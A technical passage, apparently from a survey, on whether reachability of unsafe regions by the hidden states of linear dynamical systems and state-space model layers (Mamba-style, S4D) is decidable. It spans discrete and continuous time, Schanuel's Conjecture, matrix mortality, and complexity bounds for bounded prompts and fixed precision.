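As noted at the start, counting visits becomes undecidable when the starting state may be anywhere in a semialgebraic set. *Multiple Reachability in Linear Dynamical Systems* proves this for as few as nine visits to a hyperplane in ten dimensions. The proof encodes a polynomial equation in nine unknowns y₁, …, y₉ into the starting set and builds a matrix for which one entry of the state at step n is

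(n − y₁)(n − y₂)⋯(n − y₉).

This entry is zero at nine different steps exactly when the unknowns are nine different whole numbers that occur as steps, so counting visits would decide whether the equation has such a solution.

The reduction to polytopes fails here because all the visits have to come from the same starting state. Different starting states can visit the target at two different steps without any single starting state visiting it at both. The proof also relies on a non-diagonalisable matrix, so it doesn't apply to layers made of shrinking rotations.

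In two dimensions, the same paper gives an algorithm for counting visits to a half-plane from a semialgebraic starting set. For rotations of the plane, it also covers every semialgebraic target.

### When the boundary touches the long-run behaviour

If a stable layer receives a constant input, running it for a bounded number of steps is enough to decide whether its hidden state reaches the half-space, unless the half-space's boundary passes through the limit state. Even then, the problem is hard only if further exact coincidences hold.

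The difficult case needs a positive real eigenvalue and at least one rotating pair with exactly the same absolute value. Their coefficients must also make the lowest possible value of the combined terms exactly zero. A shared decay rate can make the absolute values equal, but it doesn't ensure that the coefficients meet this second condition.

In a layer without damping, the state's long-run behaviour fills a region such as a circle or a torus instead of settling at a point. The boundary then has to touch this region without cutting through it. In the first example, with the decaying term starting at 1, this happens only when the limit is exactly 50. With a limit of 50.01, checking steps 0 to 9 is enough, because 0.6ⁿ is below 0.01 from step 10 on. With a limit of 50.000001, checking steps 0 to 27 is enough. Karimov and colleagues report that a version of the half-space problem with arbitrarily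 small disturbances at every step is decidable.

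## The same question in continuous time

Many state-space layers start from the differential equation dh/dt = Ah + Bx. Without input, its solution is a continuous path

h(t) = exp(At) h,

which has a value at every real time t ≥ 0, including the times between steps. The continuous Orbit Problem asks whether this path ever enters the target.

### Reaching one exact state

If the target is a single state y, the question is whether exp(At)h = y for some t ≥ 0. Hainry proved in 2008 that an algorithm can decide this, according to *The Continuous Skolem-Pisot Problem* (Bell, Delvenne and colleagues, 2008). *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Dantam and Pouly, 2020) cites later work showing that it can be decided in polynomial time.

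For example, suppose two entries of the hidden state start at 1 and decay at rates 1 and 2. The path is (s, s²), where s = e^(−t) falls from 1 towards 0. It passes through (1/2, 1/4) at t = ln 2 and misses (1/2, 1/3). If the rates are 1 and √2 instead, the path is (s, s^√2). By the Gelfond–Schneider theorem, s^√2 is transcendental for every algebraic s other than 0 and 1, so after the start this path never passes through a state whose entries are both rational numbers.

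### Crossing a hyperplane

For a hyperplane, the number to follow is

f(t) = c·exp(At)h.

The function f(t) is a sum of terms e^(λt), one for each eigenvalue λ of A. The coefficients are constants, or polynomials in t where an eigenvalue repeats. Such sums are called exponential polynomials, and they are exactly the solutions of linear differential equations with constant coefficients. The Continuous Skolem Problem is to decide whether f(t) = 0 for some t ≥ 0.

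Some cases are easier in continuous time because f can't change sign without passing through zero. The dominant eigenvalues here are those with the largest real part. Bell and colleagues prove that if none of the dominant eigenvalues in f is real, the path crosses the hyperplane infinitely often. In discrete time, the unsolved case at order 5 has two dominant complex pairs and a smaller real root. A continuous path with that pattern always reaches the hyperplane, but a layer's state can switch sides every time without landing on it.

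Matrices with non-negative entries are another example. In discrete time, the hyperplane question is NP-hard for them, by the proof that uses c·Aⁿh to count n-step routes through a machine. The exponential adds up the counts for all lengths:

f(t) = c·h + t(c·Ah) + t²(c·A²h)/2 + …

If c and h are also non-negative, no term is ever negative, so f has a zero if and only if f(0) = 0. Bell and colleagues use this to decide this case in polynomial time.

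They also prove that deciding whether f stays non-negative is NP-hard, even for undamped rotations. Their proof starts from a polynomial in several variables, each between −1 and 1, and replaces each variable with a cosine. If the cosines have unrelated frequencies, the path comes arbitrarily close to every combination of values, so f stays non-negative exactly when the polynomial is non-negative over that range. *Deciding subspace reachability problems with application to Skolem's Problem* also credits them with proving NP-hardness for the zero question, but they left open whether that question is NP-hard.

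### Why a bounded interval is already hard

In discrete time, a program can decide whether a layer's state hits a hyperplane in the first thousand steps by computing a thousand states. In continuous time, the interval from t = 0 to t = 1,000 contains infinitely many times, so the program has to sample some of them and bound f between the samples.

The function f(t) = 2 + 2cos t has a slope of at most 2 in absolute value. If the samples are 0.01 apart, every time is within 0.005 of a sample, and f changes by at most 0.01 between the two. A sample value above 0.01 therefore rules out a zero within 0.005 of that sample. But close to t = π, f is about (t − π)², which is below 0.01 for about 0.1 on either side. Placing the samples a hundred times closer together shrinks this stretch to a tenth of its width, but no spacing eliminates it.

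The function touches zero at π without crossing it, so π is a tangential zero. The program finds no change of sign and never proves that f stays above zero, so it runs forever. For 2.000001 + 2cos t it would stop, but it cannot distinguish the two functions until the samples are less than a millionth apart.

The program also cannot try the exact time of the zero. Bell and colleagues show that every zero after t = 0 occurs at a transcendental time, unless the polynomial coefficients of f all share a root. They also note that squaring f makes every zero tangential, so the tangential case is as hard as the whole problem. They listed the bounded question as open in 2008, and *On the Zeros of Exponential Polynomials* (Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2023) still lists it as open.

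### Schanuel's Conjecture

Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell (2015), in *On the Skolem Problem for Continuous Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that the bounded question is decidable if the following conjecture is true:

*If the complex numbers a₁, …, aₙ are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of the 2n numbers a₁, …, aₙ, e^(a₁), …, e^(aₙ) are algebraically independent.*

This is the original form of the p-adic conjecture that the SKOLEM tool's search relies on. For example, with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = πi, it implies that no non-trivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients relates e and π.

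The proof uses the conjecture to show that two exponential polynomials without a common factor can't both be zero at the same time t, except at t = 0. Suppose both are polynomials in t, e^(at) and e^(ibt), with a and b algebraic and non-zero. At a common zero, these three numbers satisfy two separate polynomial equations, so no two of them are algebraically independent, but the conjecture implies that two of them must be when t ≠ 0.

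The algorithm splits f into irreducible factors. An irreducible factor and its derivative have no common factor, so they are never zero together, and every zero of the factor is simple. For the tangential example,

2 + 2cos t = (1 + e^(it))(1 + e^(−it)).

Both factors are zero at t = π, but their derivatives are not. Each factor therefore has a simple zero there, and multiplying the two gives f its tangential zero.

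The factors can take complex values, so looking for a change of sign no longer works. In the 2023 paper, Chonev and colleagues let t be complex, cover the interval with small discs and count the zeros in each disc with a contour integral. In the factors that matter, zeros off the real line come in mirror-image pairs, so an odd count proves that the disc contains a real zero. If all the counts are zero, the interval has no real zero. Otherwise the program tries smaller discs, and it must eventually stop because the real zeros are simple. Nobody has a bound on how small the discs must be, so the running time has no known bound.

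The conjecture also affects whether the answer is correct, because the 2015 proof discards some factors that, under the conjecture, have no real zeros after t = 0. A careful checker would confirm the absence of zeros by sampling each discarded factor and proving that its absolute value stays above zero on the interval.

### Unlimited time

When the question covers all future times, its difficulty depends on the frequencies, which are the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues. Frequencies 1 and 3/2 are whole-number multiples of 1/2, so they count as one independent frequency. Frequencies 1 and √2 count as two because they are not whole-number multiples of any common number.

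Chonev and colleagues show that with one independent frequency, a program can decide whether f has infinitely many zeros and, if not, compute a time T after which there are none. Searching from 0 to T then settles the question. The same holds for two independent frequencies if no eigenvalue repeats.

With two independent frequencies and repeated eigenvalues, an algorithm would have to solve a problem in number theory. Chonev and colleagues use the function

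e^t(1 − cos t) + t(1 − cos(at)) − c·sin(at)

and its partner with + c·sin(at), for positive algebraic numbers a and c. The first term grows so fast that a late zero is possible only extremely close to a multiple of 2π, say 2πm. The other terms then force at to within about c/(πm) of another multiple, 2πn, so

|a − n/m| is at most about c/(2π²m²).

Deciding whether late zeros exist for different values of c would therefore give the approximation type of a, which measures how well fractions approximate a. Here a is an algebraic number such as the cube root of 2, and Chonev and colleagues report that essentially nothing is known about the types of algebraic numbers of degree three or more. A similar barrier applies to discrete thresholds at order 6, but the numbers there are angles of rotation.

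The two functions have order 9. For lower orders, the 2023 paper shows that the Continuous Skolem Problem is decidable if Schanuel's Conjecture holds, and that one can decide whether f has infinitely many zeros without assuming any conjecture.

| Question | Discrete steps | Continuous path |
|---|---|---|
| Reach one exact state | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Reach a hyperplane within a time limit | Compute every step | Decidable if Schanuel's Conjecture holds |
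| Reach a hyperplane at any time | Decidable up to order 4 | Decidable up to order 8 if Schanuel's Conjecture holds |

Diagonal layers such as S4D are easier than the last two rows suggest. For a diagonal layer of any size, an algorithm can decide whether the continuous path ever reaches a given hyperplane, with no unproved assumption. The proof can use the Gelfond–Schneider theorem instead of Schanuel's Conjecture. The layer's stored rates are rational numbers, so its frequencies are all rational multiples of a single frequency, and its diagonal matrix gives constant coefficients. If two factors had a common zero after t = 0, then e^(at) and e^(ibt) would both be algebraic for some non-zero rational numbers a and b, which the theorem rules out. No known algorithm decides the same question for the discrete steps of every diagonal layer.

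### Other targets and recent work

A smaller subspace requires several functions to be zero at once. For real times, f and g are both zero exactly when f² + g² is, and this sum is also an exponential polynomial. The bounded question is therefore decidable for every subspace if Schanuel's Conjecture holds, while the unbounded question remains open in general. For complex times, *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, 2026) proves that if Schanuel's Conjecture holds and two exponential polynomials have infinitely many common zeros, then a third exponential polynomial is zero at exactly those points. The sum of squares can't generally serve as the third, because it can also be zero at complex times when neither function is. The theorem adds little for a path in real time, where the sum of squares already works.

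Boxes and other polytopes are defined by inequalities. Over a bounded time, "the path enters the box" is a statement about real numbers that uses the exponential function, and sine and cosine on a bounded interval. Dantam and Pouly report that an algorithm can decide all such statements if Schanuel's Conjecture holds. They use this to show that, under the same conjecture, it is decidable whether the system can reach an exact state within a time limit, even when the inputs may vary freely between −1 and 1.

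The underlying theorem, by Macintyre and Wilkie, concerns statements with the exponential function but without sine and cosine. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) gave a new proof in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* by showing that a short list of axioms settles every such statement. Their proof also assumes Schanuel's Conjecture, as does the theorem of D'Aquino and Eterović from November 2026. A month earlier, in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*, Kojelis and Lutz (2026) called the conjecture a famous unsolved problem.

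The recent progress on the discrete problem doesn't carry over to continuous time. Bacik and colleagues note that p-adic methods are unavailable there and that researchers rely on real analysis and logic instead.

### Which check fits a deployed layer

The rotating example shows how the two answers can differ. Its states are points on a continuous path, one time unit apart, and the path's second entry at time t is 0.9ᵗ sin(t × 53.13°). The unsafe region is again every state whose second entry is at least 0.8.

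| Time | Second entry | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | Step 1 of the layer |
| 1.24 | 0.800 | The path enters the region |
| 1.57 | 0.842 | The path reaches its highest point |
| 1.92 | 0.800 | The path leaves the region |
| 2 | 0.778 | Step 2 of the layer |

The layer never computes a state between steps 1 and 2, and the earlier certificate proves that its state never enters the region, so a continuous check would raise a false alarm. It would also raise one for the line where the first entry is zero. The continuous path crosses that line at t = 1.69 and every 3.39 time units after that, but the layer's state never lands on it. The discrete check is therefore the right one for a deployed layer with a fixed step size.

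A continuous check can also miss a real hit, because some layers leave the path. In one dimension, with rate −3 and Δ = 1, S4's trapezoidal rule multiplies the state by

(1 − 1.5)/(1 + 1.5) = −0.2.

A state that starts at 1 jumps to −0.2, although the continuous path e^(−3t) stays positive. A proof about the continuous path applies to the layer only if the code follows the differential equation exactly, apart from rounding. With a constant input, this also requires the exact rule for the input term, which the released Mamba code doesn't use.

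The continuous answer matters when the step size can change. For example, someone might halve Δ to run a trained layer on data sampled twice as often. In the rotating example, step 3 then falls at t = 1.5, where the second entry is 0.840, so the system is unsafe at the smaller step size even though its rates are the same. Every moment t falls on a step for some Δ, such as Δ = t, so the state reaches the unsafe region in continuous time exactly when it does so in discrete time for at least one step size.

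The continuous-time question also covers steps of unequal length, as when a layer processes measurements taken at irregular times. Since exp(Δ₁A) exp(Δ₂A) = exp((Δ₁ + Δ₂)A), the state stays on the same path whatever the step lengths. If each step can have any length from 0.5 to 1, the state can land on any point of the path from t = 0.5 onwards. The layer is therefore safe for every choice of lengths exactly when the starting state and that part of the path are outside the unsafe region.

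Mamba's step size varies too, but each token also changes what the layer adds to the state. A proof about a single path therefore applies only to stretches of tokens where the layer adds nothing.

A continuous check is also appropriate when the path describes something physical. Dantam and Pouly give the example of a bicycle's suspension, where the wheel must not move up or down by more than a set amount. If a layer models such a system, the wheel can pass the limit between two of the layer's steps, and a check of the computed states alone would miss it.

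## Varying inputs, input-dependent matrices and nonlinear layers

In a working model, the inputs vary, the matrix may change with every token, and nonlinear functions connect the layers. For a single linear layer with no choice of input, it is an open question whether one can always decide if the hidden state ever reaches a given hyperplane. If someone can choose the tokens freely, this problem is undecidable for idealised selective layers and for idealised whole models. Limiting the prompt length or the number of bits makes it decidable, but deciding it can take an enormous amount of computation.

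### Free inputs to a fixed matrix

Fijalkow, Ouaknine and colleagues (2018), in *On the Decidability of Reachability in Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, studied the update

h(t+1) = A h(t) + u(t),

where someone picks each u(t) from a set U. In a layer, u(t) is Bx(t). They asked whether some sequence of inputs takes the state from one given point to another, and found that the answer depends on the shape of U.

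| Allowed inputs | Reaching one exact state |
|---|---|
| A subspace, or a subspace shifted away from the origin | Decidable in polynomial time |
| A shifted subspace, together with the zero input | At least as hard as the Skolem Problem |
| A polytope, such as a box | At least as hard as the Positivity Problem |
| Finitely many shifted subspaces | Undecidable |

The case of a subspace is the question that Harrison originally asked, and Kannan and Lipton's algorithm answers it.

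If the zero input is also allowed, reaching a point can be equivalent to reaching a hyperplane. Take any matrix M and add one coordinate that starts at 0 and doubles at every step. The input is either zero or a vector that adds 1 to the extra coordinate, nothing to the first and any amounts to the others. The target has 1 in the extra coordinate and 0 everywhere else. A 1 added before the last step would double to 2 or more, so the non-zero input can be used only once, at the last step. It can then correct every coordinate except the first, which must be zero under M alone. The target is therefore reachable exactly when the orbit of M hits the hyperplane where the first coordinate is zero. Bacik notes that researchers regularly use the Skolem Problem as a benchmark of hardness in this way.

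The proof for polytopes is similar. The state holds a set of probabilities, and M moves probability between the entries. An input can remove all the probabilities and copy up to the value of the first one into a checking coordinate, where the target requires ½. Two more coordinates record how much the inputs have removed. One keeps a running total and the other is reset at every step, so both can equal 1 only if the whole removal happens at the last step. Reaching the target therefore means that the first probability is at least ½ at some step, and an algorithm that decides whether this happens would solve the Positivity Problem.

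For finitely many shifted subspaces, the proof gives the state several blocks, each with its own matrix. Inputs move a vector from one block to the next, and the times of the moves determine how often each matrix acts on it. The question becomes whether some whole numbers n₁, …, n_k, possibly negative, satisfy

A_k^(n_k) ⋯ A₁^(n₁) x = y,

which is undecidable for general invertible matrices.

A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its inputs form a finite list of vectors. The undecidability proof needs inputs of unlimited size and doesn't cover such a list. For a threshold on a score, a finite list is no harder than a polytope, because

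c·h(n) = c·Aⁿh(0) + c·u(n−1) + c·Au(n−2) + … + c·Aⁿ⁻¹u(0).

Each input appears in its own term, so we can find the highest possible score by choosing the best token for each term separately. A weighted sum over a polytope is largest at a corner, so the vocabulary and the polytope it spans give the same highest score. For example, if a one-dimensional layer has decay 0.9, starts at zero and receives −1 or 1 at each step, its highest possible state after n steps is 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ). Receiving 1 at every step takes the state past 9.9 at step 44, but no input sequence takes it to 10.

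For other regions, replacing the vocabulary with a polytope can raise a false alarm. Suppose a layer's state starts at 0, and each step divides it by 3 and then adds an input of either 0 or 2/3. The state never lands strictly between 1/3 and 2/3. If we replace the two inputs with the whole interval from 0 to 2/3, the state can reach every number from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

Fijalkow and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a stable system with inputs from a polytope can reach a target, which can be any bounded polytope. The algorithm requires that the state starts at zero, the input polytope contains zero in its interior, and some power of A has only real eigenvalues. It runs two searches in parallel. One solves a linear program for each number of steps to check whether some inputs reach the target in exactly that many steps. The other looks for a hyperplane that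 separates the target from every reachable state. The difficult case is a target that touches the boundary of the reachable set, because a separating hyperplane may then need irrational coefficients. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that algebraic coefficients are always enough, so one of the searches must stop.

The eigenvalue condition excludes most rotating layers. A 2×2 rotation block with rational entries, with or without a shrinking factor, satisfies it only if the angle is a multiple of 45 degrees. Dantam and Pouly show that in continuous time, a Skolem-type problem remains even with a single input restricted to [−1, 1].

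### When each token has its own matrix

In a selective layer without an added input, the tokens w₁, …, w_n take the state h to A_(w_n) ⋯ A_(w₁) h. The hyperplane question is whether some product P of the tokens' matrices, in any order and with repeats allowed, gives c·Ph = 0.

The matrix mortality problem asks whether some product of given matrices is the zero matrix. In a layer where each token selects a matrix, a sequence of tokens with such a product would erase every earlier state. Michael Paterson proved in 1970 that the problem is undecidable for 3×3 integer matrices. According to *Undecidable problems* (2012), it is also undecidable for sets of just two 21×21 matrices, so restricting a layer to two tokens does not make the problem decidable in general.

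The 2×2 case was open until Quartz, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) proved it undecidable too in *Mortality Is Undecidable for 2 × 2 Integer Matrices* and checked the complete proof in Lean. They construct 5,798 fixed invertible matrices and one fixed starting line through the origin. No algorithm can decide, for every target line, whether some product of these matrices moves the starting line onto the target.

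In the plane, a line through the origin is a hyperplane, so the hyperplane question is undecidable for a two-dimensional selective layer with 5,798 tokens, although a polynomial-time algorithm decides it for any single 2×2 matrix. As with a single matrix, requiring stability doesn't make the question easier, because scaling all the matrices down leaves the state on the same lines through the origin.

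The proof encodes the steps of a computer program as matrices. The ratio of the state's two entries stores the program's current configuration as digits in base p, where p is a prime, and each matrix removes a specific last digit. If the last digit is a different one, the result has a factor of p in its denominator. In base 10, for example, removing a 3 from 173 gives (173 − 3)/10 = 17, but removing a 4 gives (173 − 4)/10 = 16.9. No later matrix can correct this error, so only a sequence of tokens that follows the program correctly can reach the target.

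For invertible 2×2 integer matrices, an algorithm can decide whether some product of them equals a given invertible matrix. Deciding whether a product reaches a target line is harder because the line leaves the rest of the matrix unspecified. In the construction by Quartz and colleagues, every factor has determinant p or −p, so the determinant of a target matrix fixes the number of factors, but a target line does not limit that number.

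### Diagonal matrices without an added input

Mamba and Mamba-2 use diagonal matrices, which commute. Without an added input, the state therefore depends only on how often each token occurs.

If the decays are rational, prime factorization lets us decide whether some sequence of tokens produces a given state exactly. Suppose token P multiplies the state's two entries by 1/2 and 3/4, token Q multiplies them by 3/4 and 1/2, and the state starts at (1, 1). Let the target be (27/128, 3/32). Its first entry has a factor of 3³, so Q must occur three times, and its second has a single factor of 3, so P must occur once. These counts also give the right powers of 2, so the target is reachable. In general, the exponents of the primes give linear equations for the token counts, and an algorithm can decide whether they have a solution in non-negative whole numbers.

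For a hyperplane, the weighted sum is what *Skolem-Mahler-Lech in rings of positive characteristic* (2026) calls a multi-dimensional linear recurrence sequence, with one step counter per token. When a single token repeats and all decays are positive, the entry with the slowest decay eventually outweighs the others. With several tokens, the right mixture can keep any one entry from ever outweighing the others. Baker's theorem decides the question for three entries, but number theorists have no general method for finding all solutions of such equations with four or more terms.

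If the matrices commute but are not diagonal, the hyperplane question is still undecidable in general. The nth power of [[1, 1], [0, 1]] has n in its top-right corner. Combining enough blocks of this kind gives commuting matrices for which the weighted sum is any chosen polynomial in the token counts. An algorithm for the hyperplane question could then decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in natural numbers, which is impossible. For matrices that don't commute, prescribing the order of the tokens doesn't make the problem decidable either. *On the Mortality Problem* (2019) describes the version in which some number of copies of one matrix must come first, then copies of the next, and so on. This version is undecidable in general by the same link to polynomial equations.

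### What the added input changes

Real layers also add a vector at every step, which makes the order of the tokens matter again. For example, starting from 0, adding 1 and then halving gives 0.5, while halving and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding these vectors is enough to make the hyperplane question undecidable for diagonal matrices.

Paterson's proof starts from the Post correspondence problem. Given a list of pairs of words, the problem is to decide whether there is a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, for which joining the first words in order gives the same text as joining the second words. No algorithm solves this problem, even if the last pair in the sequence is fixed in advance.

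A two-dimensional diagonal layer can represent it directly. Each entry stores one text as the digits of a decimal fraction, and each token puts a new word in front. Take the pairs (1, 211), (12, 11) and (221, 22):

| Token | New first entry | New second entry |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 211) | 0.1 s₁ + 0.1 | 0.001 s₂ + 0.211 |
| (12, 11) | 0.01 s₁ + 0.12 | 0.01 s₂ + 0.11 |
| (221, 22) | 0.001 s₁ + 0.221 | 0.01 s₂ + 0.22 |

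If the last pair must be (1, 211), the starting state is (0.1, 0.211). The tokens (221, 22), (12, 11) and (221, 22) then give

(0.2211, 0.22211), (0.122211, 0.1122211), (0.221122211, 0.221122211).

The state has reached the line s₁ = s₂, and both texts are 221122211. If an algorithm could decide, for every layer of this form, whether some tokens bring the state to that line, it would solve the Post correspondence problem.

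All the decays in this layer lie between 0 and 1, as they do in Mamba. The hyperplane question can therefore be undecidable for an idealised Mamba-style layer with two state entries. Training is unlikely to produce such weights. The construction also doesn't work in a fixed number format, because the state entries need more digits with every token.

The proof also depends on an exact equality. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) explains an older undecidability result for thresholds, which concerns probabilistic automata. The state of such an automaton is a list of probabilities, and each input letter multiplies it by that letter's matrix. In one of Bollig's examples, the state starts at (1, 0). The letter α always produces (1/3, 2/3), and the letter β swaps the two entries. The first entry is 1/3 after α and 2/3 after αβ, so the word αβ passes the threshold ½. No algorithm can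 decide for every such automaton whether some word reaches a given threshold. The matrices are generally not diagonal, so the result doesn't settle thresholds for diagonal selective layers.

### One nonlinear layer

Bollig uses probabilistic automata to prove that verification is undecidable for recurrent networks with a ReLU in their update. Each network's matrix is fixed, but with the ReLU, the input determines which part of it is applied.

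The construction makes a copy of each automaton state for each letter, so that a copy receives probability only when its letter arrives. One matrix holds the transition probabilities for all the letters. When a letter arrives, the input subtracts 1 from the new value of every copy that belongs to a different letter. A probability is never above 1, so the result is zero or negative, and the ReLU turns it into zero. The network therefore tracks the automaton's probabilities exactly, and an algorithm that decided whether any input takes such a network's output to ½ would also decide the threshold question for automata.

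Undecidability can also arise from a smooth nonlinear update with no input at all, if the starting state is not fixed. Bell (2026), in *An Undecidable Problem in Dynamics*, uses a map built from steps of the form

(t, x, y) → (t + 1, x, y(x − t − 1)).

If the starting state is (0, x, x), the last entry after n steps is x(x − 1)(x − 2)⋯(x − n), which is zero exactly when x is a whole number from 0 to n. With nine copies of x and y, the target can require that every y is zero and that the nine x's satisfy a chosen polynomial equation. Some starting state reaches this target exactly when the equation has a solution in natural numbers. The map and the set of starting states can be fixed, with only the target changing between instances. Bell's result needs only one visit to the target, while the linear version, in which the starting state may also vary, needs several.

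### Deeper layers under a repeated token

A deeper layer with a fixed matrix is linear in its own state,

h₂(t+1) = A₂h₂(t) + B₂z(t),

but z(t) is a nonlinear function of the state below, which keeps changing even when one token repeats.

The convergence argument for stable layers still works. If the lower layer's state converges and its output function is continuous, z(t) converges. A stable deeper layer then approaches the limit it would have if z were fixed at its limiting value. For example, suppose the lower state is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, the output function squares it, and the deeper layer multiplies its own state by 0.8 before adding the result. The deeper state approaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If the limit isn't on the boundary of the target, a bounded run shows whether the state reaches the target, but the length of the run depends on how fast both layers converge.

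More of the linear theory carries over if the output function is a ReLU network and the lower layer has only positive real eigenvalues. The number entering each ReLU is then a sum of exponentials, which is either zero throughout or keeps the same sign from some computable step on. After that step, the ReLU either passes the number through unchanged or outputs zero. The deeper layer's input is therefore a linear recurrence sequence again, and if that layer's matrix is fixed, so is any score on its state. Only the convergence argument still applies if the lower state rotates, because a ReLU can then keep switching on and off forever, or if the deeper layer is selective, because its matrix then changes slightly at every step.

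### Text fed back into the model

When a model generates text, each word it produces becomes its next input. Suppose a single-layer model with a linear readout always picks the word with the highest score. Its state space splits into flat-faced regions, one for each word. Within each region, the update multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, so the closed loop is a piecewise-linear map.

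Fijalkow and colleagues report that it is undecidable whether one exact state can be reached from another in piecewise-linear systems and in saturated linear systems, which cut off each entry at a maximum and a minimum. These results apply to each class as a whole, so they don't settle the narrower class in which every entry of the state has a decay below 1.

If the model samples its tokens at random and every token has a non-zero probability, any text can occur. The state can then enter the unsafe region exactly when it could with freely chosen tokens.

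### Undecidability for whole state-space models

Alsmann and Lange studied complete models with several layers. Each token has an embedding vector, and each layer has the functions gate, inc and φ described earlier. ReLU networks compute φ and the final output. A model accepts a sequence if its output after the last token is exactly 1. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether the model accepts any sequence.

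This problem includes the question of whether some prompt takes the last layer's state into a polytope. The output network can compute how much the state violates each of the polytope's inequalities and subtract the sum of these amounts from 1. The output is then 1 exactly when the state is in the polytope.

Alsmann and Lange distinguish time-invariant models, whose matrices are fixed, from diagonal models, whose diagonal matrices may depend on the input. With unlimited precision, satisfiability is undecidable for both. The proof uses Minsky machines, which have finitely many internal states and two counters. At each step, a machine can increase a counter, decrease it or test whether it is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it reaches its final state.

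The model doesn't run the machine. The prompt is a supposed record of a run, with one token for each action and the internal state that follows it, and the model checks the record in three layers:

- The first layer adds up the increases and decreases to keep the current values of both counters.
- The second layer recovers the machine's previous internal state and tests whether the recorded step was allowed.
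- The third layer adds up the errors.

The model accepts if the total error is zero and the record ends in the final state. For example, a record might increase a counter twice, decrease it once and then list its value as zero. The counter's values after these three steps are 1, 2 and 1, so the listed value is wrong, and the third layer keeps the error for the rest of the run.

To recover the previous internal state, the second layer writes it as bits and updates a number r for each bit a by the rule r(t) = ¼ r(t−1) + a(t). The range that contains r then reveals the last two bits:

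| Current bit | Previous bit | Range of r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 to 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 13/12 |
| 1 | 1 | 5/4 to 4/3 |

The ranges don't overlap, so a ReLU network can read off the previous bit.

The linear parts of all three layers are very simple, with fixed diagonal matrices whose entries are 0, ¼ and 1. The problem is undecidable because the ReLU networks can check each step and the prompt can be any record.

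Restricting selective models to decays below 1 doesn't make satisfiability decidable. The counters need an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which Mamba's decays never reach, but the layer for the Post correspondence problem uses only decays below 1. If that layer outputs 1 − |s₁ − s₂|, it accepts exactly when the two texts match.

Alsmann and Lange also show that the problem stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the prompt's length. A counter can't exceed n after n steps, so about log₂ n bits are enough to store it.

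### Bounded prompts and fixed precision

Satisfiability becomes decidable if the prompt has a maximum length or if every number has a fixed number of bits. Alsmann and Lange give the following bounds on the difficulty:

| Restriction | Time-invariant models | Diagonal models |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit, written in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit, written in binary | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
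| Constant number of bits | In PSPACE | PSPACE-complete for 6 bits or more |
| Number of bits, written in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Number of bits, written in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and EXPSPACE those that it can solve with exponential memory. NEXPTIME contains the problems for which a computer can check a guessed solution in exponential time. Complexity is measured against the length of the input, so it matters how a token limit is written. A limit of one million tokens takes a million marks in unary but 20 digits in binary.

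If the length limit is written in unary, a computer can quickly check a proposed prompt by running the model. Finding a prompt that reaches the unsafe region can still be hard, because choosing tokens can encode a problem such as picking some of the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 that add up to 17. Each token adds its number to the hidden state, and the output network checks that the total is 17 and that no token occurs twice. Computing the exact share of inputs that are unsafe is harder still. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this is #P-hard for recurrent networks, even after a single step, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

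At fixed precision, a model with L layers, d state entries per layer and b bits per entry has at most 2^(Ldb) combinations of hidden states. A long enough prompt must return the model to an earlier combination, and cutting out the tokens in between doesn't change the result. Alsmann and Lange conclude that if a model accepts any prompt, it accepts one with at most 2^(2Ldb) tokens.

For one layer with two 8-bit entries, the limit is 2³² tokens, or about 4.3 billion. For the earlier Mamba-2 layer, with 655,360 state entries in a 16-bit format, the limit has about 6.3 million decimal digits. A search can generate the prompt one token at a time and store only the current hidden states and a step count, so polynomial memory is enough, even though the running time can be exponential.

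The PSPACE-hardness proof for diagonal models translates temporal logic formulas, such as "p holds until q happens", into layers. To evaluate "until", a layer has to multiply its previous state by the current truth value of p, so its matrix must depend on the input. Time-invariant models can't do this directly, and whether satisfiability is easier for them remains open.

### What diagonal models can compute

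A follow-up paper, *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026), examines which sets of sequences such models can recognise. If the number of bits grows logarithmically, a diagonal model can compare counts. For example, it can recognise sequences with some number of a's, followed by equally many b's and equally many c's. With fixed precision, it cannot do this for sequences of every length.

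A diagonal model with fixed precision and non-negative matrix entries can't even recognise the sequences that consist of an even number of a's. Alsmann and colleagues prove that the output of such a model must eventually stop changing if the same token repeats. A time-invariant model can recognise these sequences with a matrix that swaps two entries of the state at every step.

This limitation of diagonal models makes their safety easier to check. When the same token repeats, each entry of the first layer's state moves in only one direction, provided that rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. An entry with b bits can take at most 2ᵇ values, so it stops changing within 2ᵇ steps. The second layer then receives a constant input, so the same argument applies to it and, in turn, to each later layer. The state of a model with L such layers therefore stops changing after at most about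 L × 2ᵇ steps, which is about 3.1 million steps for 48 layers and 16 bits. Running the model for that many steps shows whether the repeated token ever brings any layer's state into its unsafe region.

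## Rounding, noise and safety margins

The theorems on single orbits assume exact arithmetic, but a running layer rounds its numbers at every step. In a format with a fixed number of bits, every question about one orbit becomes decidable in principle. Rounding can also change the answer, so a proof about the exact orbit doesn't automatically apply to the code. A checker can account for rounding by proving that the layer stays safe even with a small error at every step.

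### Finitely many states

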